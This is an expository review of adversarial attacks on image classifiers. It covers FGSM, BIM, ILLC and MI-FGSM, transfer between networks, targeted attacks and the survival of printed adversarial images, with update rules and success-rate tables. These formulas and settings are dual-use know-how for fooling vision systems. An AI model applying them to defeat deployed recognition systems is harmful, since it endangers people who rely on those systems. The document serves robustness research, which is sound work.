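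For vision-language models, which learn to match pictures with text, the evidence covers only iterative methods. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) uses PGD, an iterative method, as a baseline on two tasks: finding the right caption for a picture and the right picture for a caption. Images computed on a model called ALBEF fooled ALBEF itself in 95 and 93 per cent of cases on the two tasks. The rates fell to 34 and 36 per cent on TCL, another vision-language model, and to between 22 and 31 per cent on two versions of CLIP. PGD therefore becomes much less effective when its images are transferred to another model, as BIM does on image classifiers. The test has no FGSM results for the same models, so it doesn't show whether a single step would transfer better.

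## Why do stronger attacks often transfer less?

The usual explanation is that an attack that takes many steps on one network overfits to it, exploiting details that other networks don't share. Part of the effect may simply be that an iterative attack changes the image less overall than a single step with the same budget. Whatever the cause, an attacker can avoid much of the loss in transfer. When Dong and colleagues added momentum to BIM, its images fooled other networks far more often than FGSM's did, and the attack stayed just as strong on the source network.

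### Underfitting and overfitting

In the 2016 transfer study, ILLC fooled its source network most often and other networks least often, while FGSM did the reverse. Kurakin and colleagues therefore suggested that the better a method is at fooling its source network, the worse its images transfer to others. They proposed, but did not test, one possible reason, which is that iterative methods tend to overfit to the parameters of a specific network.

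In ordinary training, a network overfits when it learns accidental details of its training images, so it does well on those images but worse on new ones. Dong and colleagues treat making an adversarial image as a kind of training, with the source networks as training data and the receiving networks as test data. In this view, an image that fools only its source network has overfitted.

FGSM has the opposite problem in their account. It assumes that the loss is linear up to the edge of the budget, and where that assumption fails, its image "underfits" even the source network. BIM follows the gradient greedily at every step and can end at a poor local maximum, where the loss peaks only because of a quirk of the source network. Different networks draw similar boundaries between classes, but each also has small exceptional regions near an image, and an attack that ends in one is unlikely to fool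 another network.

Dong and colleagues tested this by attacking Inception v3 at ε = 16 using one to ten steps. As the number of steps increased, BIM's success on Inception v3 rose to 100 per cent, while its success on three other networks gradually fell.

The cosine similarity between successive perturbations was lower for BIM than for a version with momentum, so BIM changes direction more from step to step.

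### Momentum

The version with momentum is the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM). It keeps a running sum of gradients, g, and steps in the direction of its sign:

g_0 = 0, X_0 = X

g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + ∇_X J(X_t, y_true) / ‖∇_X J(X_t, y_true)‖₁

X_{t+1} = X_t + α · sign(g_{t+1})

The step size α is ε/T for T steps. The raw gradients vary a lot in size, so each is divided by its L1 norm to make every step contribute similarly to the sum. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old sum carries over. If μ = 0 the method is BIM, and if μ = 1 all past gradients count equally. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 and found that transfer peaked at around 1.

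BIM and MI-FGSM take different paths in the earlier two-pixel example, where J = u + v − 0.4v². With steps of size 1, both move first to (1, 1) and then to (2, 2). The slope in v is now negative, so BIM moves v back to 1. In MI-FGSM, the two earlier positive gradients still outweigh the new one, so v continues to 3 before returning to 2. Both methods reach (4, 2) after four steps, with J = 4.4. Momentum can therefore carry an attack past a small peak, but it doesn't guarantee a higher loss on the source network.

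On other networks it made a large difference. These are the success rates for images computed on Inception v3 at ε = 16, with ten steps for the iterative methods:

| Method | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| BIM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

MI-FGSM beat both older methods in all twelve pairings of ordinary networks. It also beat them on all three networks defended by ensemble adversarial training, whichever ordinary network was the source, though its success rate against those three never exceeded 26.1 per cent. When three ordinary networks were used together as the source, MI-FGSM fooled the fourth on 69.6 to 87.9 per cent of the photographs, compared with 43.5 to 72.1 per cent for BIM.

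These results rule out a fixed trade-off between strength and transfer, because an attack can fool its source network every time and still transfer better than FGSM. The inverse relationship that Kurakin and colleagues found in 2016 applies to FGSM, BIM and ILLC with the settings they used, and three methods are too few to establish a general law. The table doesn't show whether BIM or MI-FGSM reaches the higher loss, because success on the source network cannot rise above 100 per cent.

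The gain from momentum has held up. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues computed images on ResNet-50 and found that those made with MI-FGSM fooled Inception v3 37.4 per cent of the time, compared with 32.8 per cent for FGSM and 17.7 per cent for BIM. FGSM beat MI-FGSM in only one column of the results, by 15.8 per cent to 13.3 per cent, against DiffPure, a defence that cleans each image with a generative model before classifying it.

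### Larger changes or better directions?

Momentum also makes the total change larger, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this alone may improve transfer, whatever the direction of the change.

A short calculation shows how hard it is to separate this explanation from the one about steadier directions. Each sign step of size α has an RMS size of α. If every pair of steps has the same cosine similarity c, and no pixel value reaches 0 or 255, then after T steps the total change has the size:

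RMS = α · √(T + T(T − 1)c)

For ten steps of 1.6, this gives 7.0 if c = 0.1, 11.9 if c = 0.5 and 16 if c = 1. Low similarity between steps and a small total change are therefore two descriptions of the same behaviour, and the cosine measurements cannot separate them. The test with one to ten steps has the same weakness, because multiple steps can cancel one another, so the total change probably shrank as the number of steps grew.

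An L2 budget allows a fairer comparison, because it limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Dong and colleagues repeated their single-source tests with a limit of 16√N for N pixel values, the length of a change of 16 in every value. In these versions each step follows the gradient itself instead of its sign. The table gives averages over the twelve pairings of ordinary networks, calculated from their results:

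| Budget | One step | Iterative | Iterative with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, ε = 16 | 28.6% | 24.2% | 52.4% |
| L2, 16√N | 42.5% | 42.3% | 68.5% |

Under the L2 budget, FGSM no longer leads BIM, and each wins six of the twelve pairings. This supports the view that FGSM's advantage comes largely from changing the image more. BIM's change may even fall short of the budget, because its steps can still cancel, and in that case BIM matches FGSM with a smaller change. But FGSM still won every comparison on the three defended networks, so the size of the change doesn't fully explain its advantage.

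Perturbation size also cannot explain why the momentum attack succeeds far more often on other networks than the one-step attack. The one-step attack already uses the full L2 length, which the momentum attack cannot exceed, so the momentum attack's direction must be better suited to those networks.

Averaging over several source networks also improves transfer, because it reduces overfitting to any one of them. When Dong and colleagues used three source networks instead of one, BIM's transfer improved much more than FGSM's. Overfitting would explain this difference, since FGSM computes only one gradient and has less opportunity to adapt to a particular network.

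### The choice of source network

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, looked for the cause in the networks instead of the attack. One of their measures is gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between the two networks' gradients for the same image. With g_s for the source network's gradient and g_r for the receiving network's, an L2 step of length ε along g_s raises the receiving network's loss by approximately:

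ε · ‖g_r‖₂ · cos(g_s, g_r)

An attack transfers well if the receiving network's gradient is large and points in a similar direction to the source network's gradient. Demontis and colleagues also found that less complex source networks, such as strongly regularised ones, tend to produce images that transfer better. The loss of these networks varies less across the input space, so an attack has fewer local irregularities to exploit.

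This explanation mostly complements the overfitting one. FGSM and the first step of BIM use the same gradient from the same network, so gradient alignment at the clean photograph cannot by itself explain why one transfers better. The difference must arise in BIM's later steps, where a rough loss surface in the source network makes BIM more likely to move in directions that don't transfer.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) estimates how much the choice of source network can matter. It models attack and defence as a game and compares an attacker who can use only undefended source networks with one who can also choose a defended network. The wider choice multiplied the expected loss of accuracy by 3.73 on CIFAR-10 and by 2.15 on ImageNet, increases of 12.58 and 4.22 percentage points. Most earlier benchmarks allowed only undefended sources,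 so they may have understated how well transfer attacks work against defended networks.

However, using a defended source network doesn't always improve transfer. The Step-LL-trained networks that Tramèr and colleagues tested had masked gradients, and adversarial images made on them transferred worse than those made on ordinary networks.

### Steps and targets

ILLC differs from FGSM both in taking many steps and in having a target class. Separating these two factors requires Step-LL, which has the same target but takes only one step. Kurakin and colleagues did not report its transfer to other networks in their study, but Tramèr and colleagues did. These are the top-1 error rates on Inception v4 for images computed on Inception v3 with a budget of about 16:

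| | One step | Many steps |
|---|---|---|
| Away from the true class | FGSM: 45% | BIM: 42% |
| Towards the least likely class | Step-LL: 39.2% | ILLC: 27% |

Taking many steps lowers the error rate by 3 points when the attack moves away from the true class, and using a target lowers it by about 6 points when the attack takes one step. If these reductions simply added up, ILLC, which does both, would cause an error rate of about 36 per cent, but the actual rate is 9 points lower. Inception v4 misclassifies about a fifth of clean photographs, so ILLC causes few additional errors.

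The gap is similar in the opposite direction. When images computed on Inception v4 were tested on two copies of Inception v3, the error rates were 47 and 51 per cent for FGSM, 43 and 46 per cent for BIM, and 30 and 31 per cent for ILLC. Tramèr and colleagues reported 43.8 per cent for Step-LL on their copy.

The ILLC update rule suggests a reason. ILLC's early steps mainly push the true class's score down, as Step-LL's single step does. Once the source network has switched to another class, the true class has little weight left in ILLC's gradient, and the remaining steps raise the least likely class above whichever classes now lead. BIM instead pushes against the true class at every step. ILLC may therefore use much of its budget to change a ranking among wrong classes that matters only on the source network, while another network still recognises the original object. No experiment has tested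 this directly.

The comparison is imperfect because it combines two studies. Kurakin and colleagues used 1,000 photographs and networks they had trained themselves, while Tramèr and colleagues used 10,000 photographs and publicly available networks. The standard error is about 1.6 points in the smaller sample and 0.5 in the larger, so the 3-point gap between FGSM and BIM is uncertain, but the 12-point gap between Step-LL and ILLC isn't. The two studies' copies of Inception v3 do seem comparable, since white-box Step-LL produced error rates of 70.5 per cent on one and 69.6 per cent on the other. BIM's unexplained failures on its source networks could also have affected its transfer.

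The pattern is different under the stricter top-5 measure, where error rates were 22 per cent for FGSM, 13 for BIM, 14.9 for Step-LL and 9 for ILLC. Iterating FGSM (BIM) and targeting the least likely class (Step-LL) each reduce top-5 errors substantially. For top-1 errors, only combining the two (ILLC) greatly reduces transfer.

### A random first step

R+Step-LL, which moves each pixel value at random before taking its gradient step, is another attack that becomes stronger on its own network and weaker on others. It uses only one gradient, so a long greedy search cannot be the cause. Tramèr and colleagues tested it between five networks and found a lower error rate than Step-LL's in all twenty transfer pairings. Some of their top-1 error rates are:

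| Source network | Receiving network | Step-LL | R+Step-LL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Same network (white-box) | 69.6% | 80.0% |
| Inception v3 | Inception v4 | 39.2% | 37.2% |
| Inception v4 | Inception v3 | 43.8% | 42.6% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | Inception v3 | 42.1% | 38.5% |
| Step-LL-trained Inception v3 | Ordinary Inception v3 | 36.4% | 26.7% |

The size of the perturbation partly explains this too. When the random step uses half of ε, the gradient step cancels it for about half of the pixel values and brings the change to the full ε for the rest. The RMS change is then about 16/√2, or 11.3, instead of 16.

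Between ordinary networks, the loss is only 1.2 to 3.6 points, even though the change is almost 30 per cent smaller, so the randomised attack may have a slightly better direction for its size.

Transfer falls much more when the source network was trained on Step-LL images. An ordinary Inception v3 misclassifies 22.0 per cent of clean photographs. Step-LL images from the trained network raise that error by 14.4 points, while R+Step-LL images raise it by only 4.7. The random step helps the attack get around the trained network's masked gradient, but the direction it finds is of little use against other networks.

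### Reaching the target class on another network

ILLC's error rate counts any wrong answer, but it is much harder to make another network output the chosen target class. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that untargeted images transferred easily, but that other networks almost never classified targeted images as the target class. Kurakin and colleagues' report on the 2017 NIPS contests includes a similar result from FatFingers, the team that finished third in the targeted contest. The team computed targeted images on single networks with ten steps and tested them on many others. The images lowered the other networks' accuracy, but those networks classified almost none of them as the target class.

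Computing the images on several source networks helped a little. Dong and colleagues used six, with 20 steps and a perturbation budget of 48, three times their usual one. BIM produced the target class on held-out ordinary networks 3.3 to 9.0 per cent of the time, and MI-FGSM 11.4 to 17.6 per cent. FGSM never exceeded 0.5 per cent, even on the source networks. No method reached 1 per cent on defended networks. The 2016 ranking is therefore reversed when the receiving network has to output a particular class.

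Later work traced much of the difficulty of transferring targeted attacks to short runs. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) showed that untargeted attacks soon reach their best transfer rate, but targeted ones need far more steps than the usual 20 or fewer. The paper ran targeted attacks for up to 300 steps of size 2 at ε = 16. Each attack used momentum, smoothed the gradient, and randomly resized and padded the image before each gradient computation.

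They also replaced the cross-entropy loss with a "logit loss", the negative of the target class's score:

L = −z_target

The table gives the percentage of 1,000 images that the receiving network assigned to the target class after 20 and 300 steps:

| Source network | Receiving network | Cross-entropy, 20 / 300 steps | Logit loss, 20 / 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 26.9 / 42.6 | 29.3 / 72.5 |
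| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 17.3 / 30.4 | 24.0 / 62.7 |
| ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | 2.4 / 4.1 | 3.0 / 9.4 |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | 0.7 / 0.6 | 3.3 / 11.2 |
| Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | 0.6 / 2.4 | 0.8 / 2.9 |

*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) repeated the logit attack with the same four networks, averaged five runs, and obtained rates within about 2 points of these after 300 steps.

Attacks run for 300 steps transferred better than those run for 20 in nearly every case, provided that the attack also varied the image, so long runs do not always cause overfitting. Random resizing and padding produced substantial targeted transfer on their own, but momentum or gradient smoothing alone made little difference. Showing the source network a slightly different image at each step works like data augmentation in training, making it harder for the attack to overfit to accidental details. Zhao and colleagues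 add that momentum can steady the steps but cannot point them more accurately towards a particular class.

They explain the logit loss's advantage by the size of the gradient. With p_t for the target class's probability and z_t for its score, the slopes of the two losses are:

cross-entropy: ∂J/∂z_t = p_t − 1

logit loss: ∂L/∂z_t = −1

As the attack succeeds on the source network, p_t approaches 1 and the cross-entropy slope shrinks towards zero. The logit slope stays constant. This cannot be the whole reason, however, because the sign function discards the gradient's size and MI-FGSM has already rescaled each gradient. Written out for the whole image, the cross-entropy direction is:

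−∇J = (1 − p_t) · [ ∇z_t − Σ_{k≠t} (p_k / (1 − p_t)) · ∇z_k ]

Taking the sign of the gradient removes the factor in front of it, unless that factor is too small for the computer to represent. The two losses then differ only in the direction of their gradients. Cross-entropy raises the target class's score relative to the classes currently competing with it on the source network, while the logit loss raises the target's score regardless of the other classes. The competing classes may be different on another network, which may be why the logit loss transfers better.

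Transfer also depends on the target class. Zhao and colleagues varied the target's rank in the network's prediction for the clean photograph. With cross-entropy, the targeted transfer rate fell from 89.9 per cent for the second-ranked class to 49.7 per cent for the 200th and 25.1 per cent for the 1,000th, the least likely class. With the logit loss, the figures were 83.8, 75.0 and 52.8 per cent. ILLC therefore combined several disadvantages for targeted transfer: the hardest target rank, a loss that transfers poorly, at most 20 steps at ε = 16, and no variation of the image.

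Short runs can also produce the wrong ranking of methods. In a test with several similar source networks, a loss called Po+Trip scored 56.8 per cent against cross-entropy's 51.6 per cent after 20 steps, but 84.4 per cent against 87.7 per cent after 100. Gu and colleagues likewise say the field overestimated the difficulty because its runs were too short.

The attacks succeeded less often on a commercial service. Zhao and colleagues sent 100 images computed on four networks to Google Cloud Vision, an image-recognition service whose networks they could not inspect. The target class appeared among the returned labels for 18 images made with the logit loss and 7 made with cross-entropy. With each loss, the true class no longer appeared among the labels for 51 images.

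Targeted attacks transfer at low rates both to and from Inception v3. Zhao and colleagues suspect that its complex design is the cause, but they do not establish this. Since most of the original comparisons used the Inception family, their transfer rates may not represent other networks well.

### Tests from 2026

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows that success on the source network predicts transfer only weakly. In their targeted tests with 300 steps, two attacks called SU and L2T both made ResNet-50 output the target class every time, but on Inception v3 SU succeeded on only 2.8 per cent of images and L2T on 79.4 per cent. L2T searches for the most useful combination of image transformations at each step, but it reached the target class on only 0.2 per cent of images on an adversarially trained network.

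Untargeted attacks have also become both strong and transferable. One of them, OPS, applies random changes to the image and transformations to the source network's input. It fooled ResNet-50 on 99.8 per cent of images, Inception v3 on 98.7 per cent and a vision transformer on 90.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues conclude that attacks tend to transfer better when they average gradients over nearby images or look for flat regions of high loss. The benefit of flatness fits the overfitting explanation, because a small difference between two networks' loss surfaces matters less on a broad plateau than on a narrow peak.

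In one comparison that ran all attacks under the same settings, several newer gradient-based attacks transferred less well than VMI-FGSM, an older method. Some published improvements therefore come from comparing against weak baselines rather than from better attacks.

The usual budget may also make transfer attacks look more effective than they are. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) recommends testing untargeted attacks mainly at ε = 4, because a large change can cause errors just by distorting the picture. It keeps ε = 16 for targeted attacks, where random damage is unlikely to produce the chosen class. It uses only images that every network under comparison classifies correctly before the attack. At ε = 4, most targeted attacks almost never succeeded, so even the improved methods depend heavily on a large budget.

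## Which images survive being printed and photographed?

FGSM images survive printing and photographing best, BIM images second best, and ILLC images worst. When images made at ε = 16 were printed and photographed with a phone, the network correctly classified one in eight of the FGSM images that had fooled it before printing, but more than seven in ten of the ILLC images. The three methods usually rank in the same order when their images are shown to other networks.

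The evidence comes from *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, a July 2016 paper by Kurakin and colleagues. Earlier attacks fed exact pixel values straight to the neural network. An attacker who holds a picture up to a camera can't do that, because the printer, the lighting and the lens all alter the values. Kurakin and colleagues computed their images without allowing for the camera, so they regarded their results as a lower bound on what a specialised attack could achieve.

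### The destruction rate

To measure the damage, they defined the destruction rate. Among the images that fooled the network, it is the share that the network classifies correctly again after a transformation T:

d = Σ_k C(X_k, y_k) · [1 − C(X_k^adv, y_k)] · C(T(X_k^adv), y_k) / Σ_k C(X_k, y_k) · [1 − C(X_k^adv, y_k)]

X_k is a clean picture, y_k is its true class and X_k^adv is the adversarial version. C is 1 if the network gives the true class and 0 if it doesn't. The denominator is the number of pictures that the network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The numerator is the number of those that the network classified correctly again after T was applied.

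Suppose an attacker starts with ten pictures. The network classifies eight of the clean ones correctly, and the attack fools it on six of those eight. After printing and photographing, the network classifies two of the six correctly again. The destruction rate is 2/6, or 33 per cent. The other four pictures don't count, even if the network misclassifies one of them only after it is photographed.

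A low destruction rate is good for the attacker. One minus this rate is analogous to the transfer rate, except that the camera and the original network together replace the receiving network.

### Printer, phone and QR codes

Kurakin and colleagues put several pairs of clean and adversarial pictures on each page, with a QR code in every corner. They saved the pages without lossy compression, converted them to PDF and printed them at 600 dots per inch on an ordinary office printer, a Ricoh MP C5503.

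They then photographed each page by hand with a Nexus 5x phone, in normal indoor lighting and with the camera pointed roughly straight at the page. They deliberately did not control the light, angle or distance carefully, because variation in these could destroy changes that depend on exact pixel values.

A program located the four QR codes, warped the photo to move them to known positions, and cut out each picture as a square of the original size. If it missed a code, the experimenters discarded the whole photo. They typically lost 3 to 6 per cent of the images this way. The same Inception v3 model used to compute the attacks then classified the cropped pictures.

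Each combination of method and budget had its own 102 pictures, chosen in one of two ways:

- **Random pictures** show how an attacker would do with whatever picture comes along. The network may misclassify some of them without an attack, and the attack may fail on others.
- **Prefiltered pictures** show how an attacker would do who can choose the picture. The network had to classify the clean version correctly. On the adversarial version, its top answer had to be wrong with a probability of at least 0.8, and the true class had to be outside the top five.

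An attacker who has the weights can apply this filter before printing. The network already misclassifies every image that passes the filter, so the destruction rate is the network's accuracy on the adversarial photos.

These are the top-1 destruction rates:

| Method | Random, ε = 8 | Random, ε = 16 | Prefiltered, ε = 8 | Prefiltered, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 33.3% | 12.5% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
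| BIM | 52.1% | 40.4% | 64.7% | 60.0% |
| ILLC | 86.3% | 72.2% | 88.9% | 87.5% |

The methods rank in the same order in all four columns, and more images always survive with the larger budget. About 60 per cent of the successful BIM images survived when the pictures were chosen at random and the budget was 16, so Yuan and colleagues' later summary that iterative methods "cannot resist" photographing is too strong.

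Printing and photographing an adversarial image is more likely to return the true class to the network's top five than to first place, which Kurakin and colleagues point out is harder. For prefiltered FGSM images, the top-5 destruction rate was 39.4 per cent at ε = 16 and 70.8 per cent at ε = 8, compared with top-1 rates of 5.1 and 14.6 per cent. In most of the cases where the true class returned to the top five, it did not reach first place, so the network was still wrong, but less badly.

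### How certain are the rates?

The destruction rate excludes pictures on which the attack failed, so the rates for random pictures are based on quite small samples. The published percentages fit the following counts at ε = 16. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from these counts.

| Method | Random: restored, of those fooled | Range | Prefiltered: restored, of those fooled | Range |
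|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 6 of 48 | 6–25% | 5 of 99 | 2–11% |
| BIM | 21 of 52 | 28–54% | 54 of 90 | 50–70% |
| ILLC | 52 of 72 | 61–81% | 84 of 96 | 79–93% |

None of the ranges for different methods overlap, so the order at ε = 16 is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence from random pictures is weaker at ε = 8, where the counts are 16 of 48 for FGSM and 25 of 48 for BIM, a gap of 19 percentage points with a standard error of about 10. The gap for prefiltered pictures at ε = 8 is much clearer, at 50 points.

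The real uncertainty is larger than these ranges suggest. Pictures on the same page share one photo, so poor lighting or focus affects them together. The experiment also used only one printer, one phone and one network. Wiyatno and colleagues note that the camera was always right in front of the page, with only small variations in lighting, distance and angle. Later physical tests don't all produce the same order. When Xu, Szyller and colleagues tested six printed pictures in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), FGSM and PGD did about equally well. In *AdvGen* (2023), BIM kept more of its success than FGSM on printed faces.

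### Counting every picture

The destruction rate answers only what happens to images that have already fooled the network. An attacker who can't choose the picture cares about the total number of errors. The next table shows the network's top-1 accuracy on photos of all the random pictures, including those that the attack had failed on:

| Method | ε | Clean photos | Adversarial photos | Accuracy lost to the attack |
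|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8 | 70.6% | 49.0% | 21.6 points |
| BIM | 8 | 72.5% | 51.0% | 21.5 points |
| ILLC | 8 | 76.5% | 69.6% | 6.9 points |
| FGSM | 16 | 79.8% | 36.4% | 43.4 points |
| BIM | 16 | 72.9% | 49.0% | 23.9 points |
| ILLC | 16 | 71.1% | 60.0% | 11.1 points |

At ε = 8, photographed FGSM and BIM images reduce the network's accuracy equally. Photographing the prints undid more of BIM's successes, but the network classified more of the FGSM photos correctly among the images that the destruction rate leaves out. FGSM is clearly more effective only at ε = 16, since each figure in the last column has a standard error of up to about 7 points. ILLC is the least effective at both budgets, although it was almost perfect before printing. At ε = 16, the network's accuracy rose from 1.0 to 60.0 per cent on ILLC images, but only from 36.3 to 36.4 per cent on FGSM images.

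Subtracting the errors on clean photos matters because the camera itself causes some errors. Among the prefiltered pictures at ε = 16, the network misclassified 12 of the 96 ILLC photos and 4 of the 96 clean photos. Up to a third of the apparent survivors may therefore be unrelated to the attack.

The destruction rate also treats all wrong answers alike. If the network classifies an ILLC image of a dog as an aeroplane, and the photo of that image as a different breed of dog, the image counts as having survived. The blog post *Thoughts on “Adversarial examples in the physical world”* (decomposition.al, 2016) notes that the paper doesn't report whether the network made the same mistake before and after photographing, and guesses that it probably did. The published rates give only an upper limit on the share of successful ILLC images that kept their target class. At ε = 16, that limit is 28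 per cent for images from random pictures and 12.5 per cent for the prefiltered ones. The true shares may be far lower, because targeted images rarely reach their target on another network.

Printed images can also fool a network other than the one the attacker used to make them. According to an update to the decomposition.al post, Kurakin and colleagues later added a 2016 demonstration in which they fooled an open-source phone app that runs a differently trained classifier.

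### Why confident successes helped only FGSM

With the prefilter, the destruction rate fell for FGSM but rose for BIM and ILLC, at both budgets. Kurakin and colleagues called the rise unexpected. A confident mistake should be harder to undo than a narrow one, so one would expect the prefilter to lower the rate for every method.

A simple model shows how the filter can have opposite effects. Suppose the true class's score leads the wrong class's by m on the clean picture, and the adversarial change shifts the difference by E in favour of the wrong class. The attack succeeds if E is greater than m. If printing and photographing preserve a share r of that effect, the photo still fools the network if:

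r · E > m

With m = 5, an FGSM image that only just succeeds, with E = 5.5, survives only if r is above 0.91. The prefilter removes such images by keeping only those in which the wrong class has a probability of at least 0.8 and the true class is outside the top five. All the other classes then share at most 0.2, and the true class has a probability of at most 0.04. The wrong class is therefore at least 20 times as probable as the true one, which means a lead of at least 3.0 in score. E must then be at least 8, so the image survives whenever r is above about 0.63.

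The filter selects for a large E, but an attacker who looks only at the network's confidence learns nothing about r. Suppose an iterative attack reaches E = 20 with a pattern so fine that the camera preserves only a fifth of its effect (r = 0.2). The remaining effect is 4, and the network goes back to choosing the true class. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods often reach very high confidence through "subtle co-adaptations", meaning pixel changes that depend closely on one another and can't survive the camera.

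The filter also selects different pictures for each method. At ε = 16, FGSM pushed the true class out of the top five for only about 40 per cent of random pictures, so its prefiltered set comes from the pictures that are easiest to attack. ILLC did so for 99 per cent. The clean photos show the difference:

| Method | ε = 8: clean photos misclassified | ε = 16: clean photos misclassified |
|---|---|---|
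| FGSM | 22.9% | 18.2% |
| BIM | 10.8% | 6.7% |
| ILLC | 4.0% | 4.2% |

The network had classified all of these clean pictures correctly before printing, but in the FGSM sets, the camera alone made it misclassify about a fifth of them. Those misclassified pictures probably had a small m, so their adversarial versions could survive even if the camera weakened the adversarial pattern a lot. Part of FGSM's very low destruction rate therefore comes from the choice of pictures rather than the method's pattern.

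Kurakin and colleagues also found that BIM and ILLC caused fewer total errors on prefiltered pictures than on random ones. At ε = 16, the network misclassified 51 per cent of the random BIM photos and 40 per cent of the prefiltered ones, compared with 40 and 12.5 per cent for ILLC. But the random sets contain many pictures that the network gets wrong without any attack. After subtracting those errors, the error added by BIM rises from 24 points on random pictures to 33 on prefiltered ones, and the error added by ILLC falls only from 11 points to 8. The rise in the destruction rates supports co-adaptation, but only modestly. None of the four increases exceeds about 2.4 standard errors, and for ILLC at ε = 8 the rate rose by only 2.6 points.

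### Brightness, blur, noise and compression

Printing and photographing change a picture in many ways at once. To separate these effects, Kurakin and colleagues applied one transformation at a time by computer. They used the same 1,000 validation pictures and a budget of 16 for every test.

| Transformation | Destruction rate for FGSM and BIM | Destruction rate for ILLC |
|---|---|---|
| Changing brightness or contrast | Below 5% | Below 20% |
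| Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise or JPEG compression | Higher, up to 80–90% for BIM and ILLC | Higher, up to 80–90% for BIM and ILLC |

FGSM images were again the most robust overall, and ILLC images the least. No transformation destroyed all the adversarial images. These results are more precise than those from the photos. If the three methods produced about the same accuracies here as on the full validation set, roughly 400 to 800 of the 1,000 pictures would count towards each rate, and the standard errors would be at most about 2.5 points.

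The arithmetic of each transformation suggests why the first row is so much lower. With b for a change in brightness, c for a change in contrast, and δ for the adversarial change, the network receives:

brightness: (X + δ) + b = (X + b) + δ

contrast: c · (X + δ) = cX + cδ

Brightening an image leaves the adversarial change δ unchanged, except where a value reaches 0 or 255. Changing the contrast scales the picture and δ by the same factor. Blur replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, so if one pixel value has gone up by 16 and the next has gone down by 16, the two changes largely cancel, while broad shapes remain. JPEG compression stores fine detail coarsely and discards some of it, which removes many small changes between neighbouring pixels. Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount to every value.

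Blur, noise and compression probably explain more of the camera's effect than brightness and contrast do. But the paper doesn't break the photo results down by cause, and real photos also include small cropping and alignment errors that none of these tests reproduce. Kurakin and colleagues left out several tests that added little, such as median blur, which gave results similar to Gaussian blur, and repeated compression, which gave results similar to compressing once.

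### Subtle patterns or smaller changes?

Kurakin and colleagues say FGSM has an advantage because iterative methods exploit subtler changes, which the camera is more likely to destroy. "Subtler" could mean that the pixel changes work only in exact combination, or that they are smaller.

BIM and ILLC changes usually have a much smaller Euclidean length than FGSM changes, which have the greatest length the budget allows, according to the formula in *Make Some Noise* (2022). A printer and a camera add about equally strong errors to every picture, so a larger change should stand out better against them. Larger changes are also easier for people to see, and according to the decomposition.al post, a suspicious viewer would spot FGSM images most easily.

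The 2016 results allow a rough test of this explanation. FGSM at ε = 8 changes nearly every value by 8. Chen and colleagues measured an RMS change of about 7 for PGD at ε = 16, so if BIM and ILLC resemble PGD in this respect, their images at ε = 16 are about as large overall as FGSM images at ε = 8:

| Method | Random pictures | Prefiltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 8 | 33.3% | 14.6% |
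| BIM, ε = 16 | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| ILLC, ε = 16 | 72.2% | 87.5% |

On random pictures, FGSM's lead over BIM shrinks from 28 points to 7, which is less than one standard error, so the size of the changes could explain most of the 28 points. On prefiltered pictures the lead is still 45 points, and the more fragile pictures in the FGSM set probably account for only part of it. The comparison depends on an estimate, taken from PGD, of how large BIM's changes are. If they are larger than estimated, FGSM did at least as well with a smaller change, and size explains less of its lead.

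ILLC may come last because it aims for a specific target class, which may also be why its images transfer poorly to other networks. If the later steps mostly raise the target above other wrong classes, the true class needs a smaller gain to rank first again when the camera weakens the adversarial changes. No experiment has tested this on photos. The size of the changes is a poor explanation. ILLC's steps match BIM's, so its changes are probably similar in size, yet the camera undid far more of its successes.

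In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), Guo, Rana and colleagues compared FGSM and BIM using changes of equal Euclidean length, about 6 per cent of the image's. They computed the adversarial images on an ordinary ResNet-50, applied transformations designed to remove the adversarial changes, and tested the results on four networks trained on transformed pictures. One transformation rebuilds a picture as smoothly as possible from a random half of its pixels. Another, image quilting, pieces it together from small patches of clean photographs.

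FGSM lowered accuracy more than BIM in all twelve combinations of network and defence, but only by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points. The largest gaps were all on Inception v4, and the gap on the other three networks was never more than 0.4 points. This suggests FGSM's advantage nearly disappears at equal size. But the defences were so effective that neither attack lowered accuracy by more than 7 points, which left little room for a difference to show.

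A second test left more room. This time Guo and colleagues computed the images on the retrained networks themselves, and the attacker still didn't know about the transformation:

| Transformation | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under BIM |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | 49.5% | 43.9% |
| Smooth rebuilding from random pixels | 31.4% | 41.0% |
| Image quilting | 39.6% | 33.2% |

BIM did more harm with two of the three transformations and FGSM with the third, so FGSM has no consistent advantage when both methods change the images by the same amount. But these figures count every picture, and BIM fooled the undefended network more often to begin with, so they don't show which method lost more of its successes to the transformations.

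The other meaning of "subtle" also has some support. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, found a way to measure how far pixel changes depend on one another. With v for the gain that a set of changes gives the wrong class, the interaction between two changes, a and b, is:

I = v(a and b) − v(a) − v(b)

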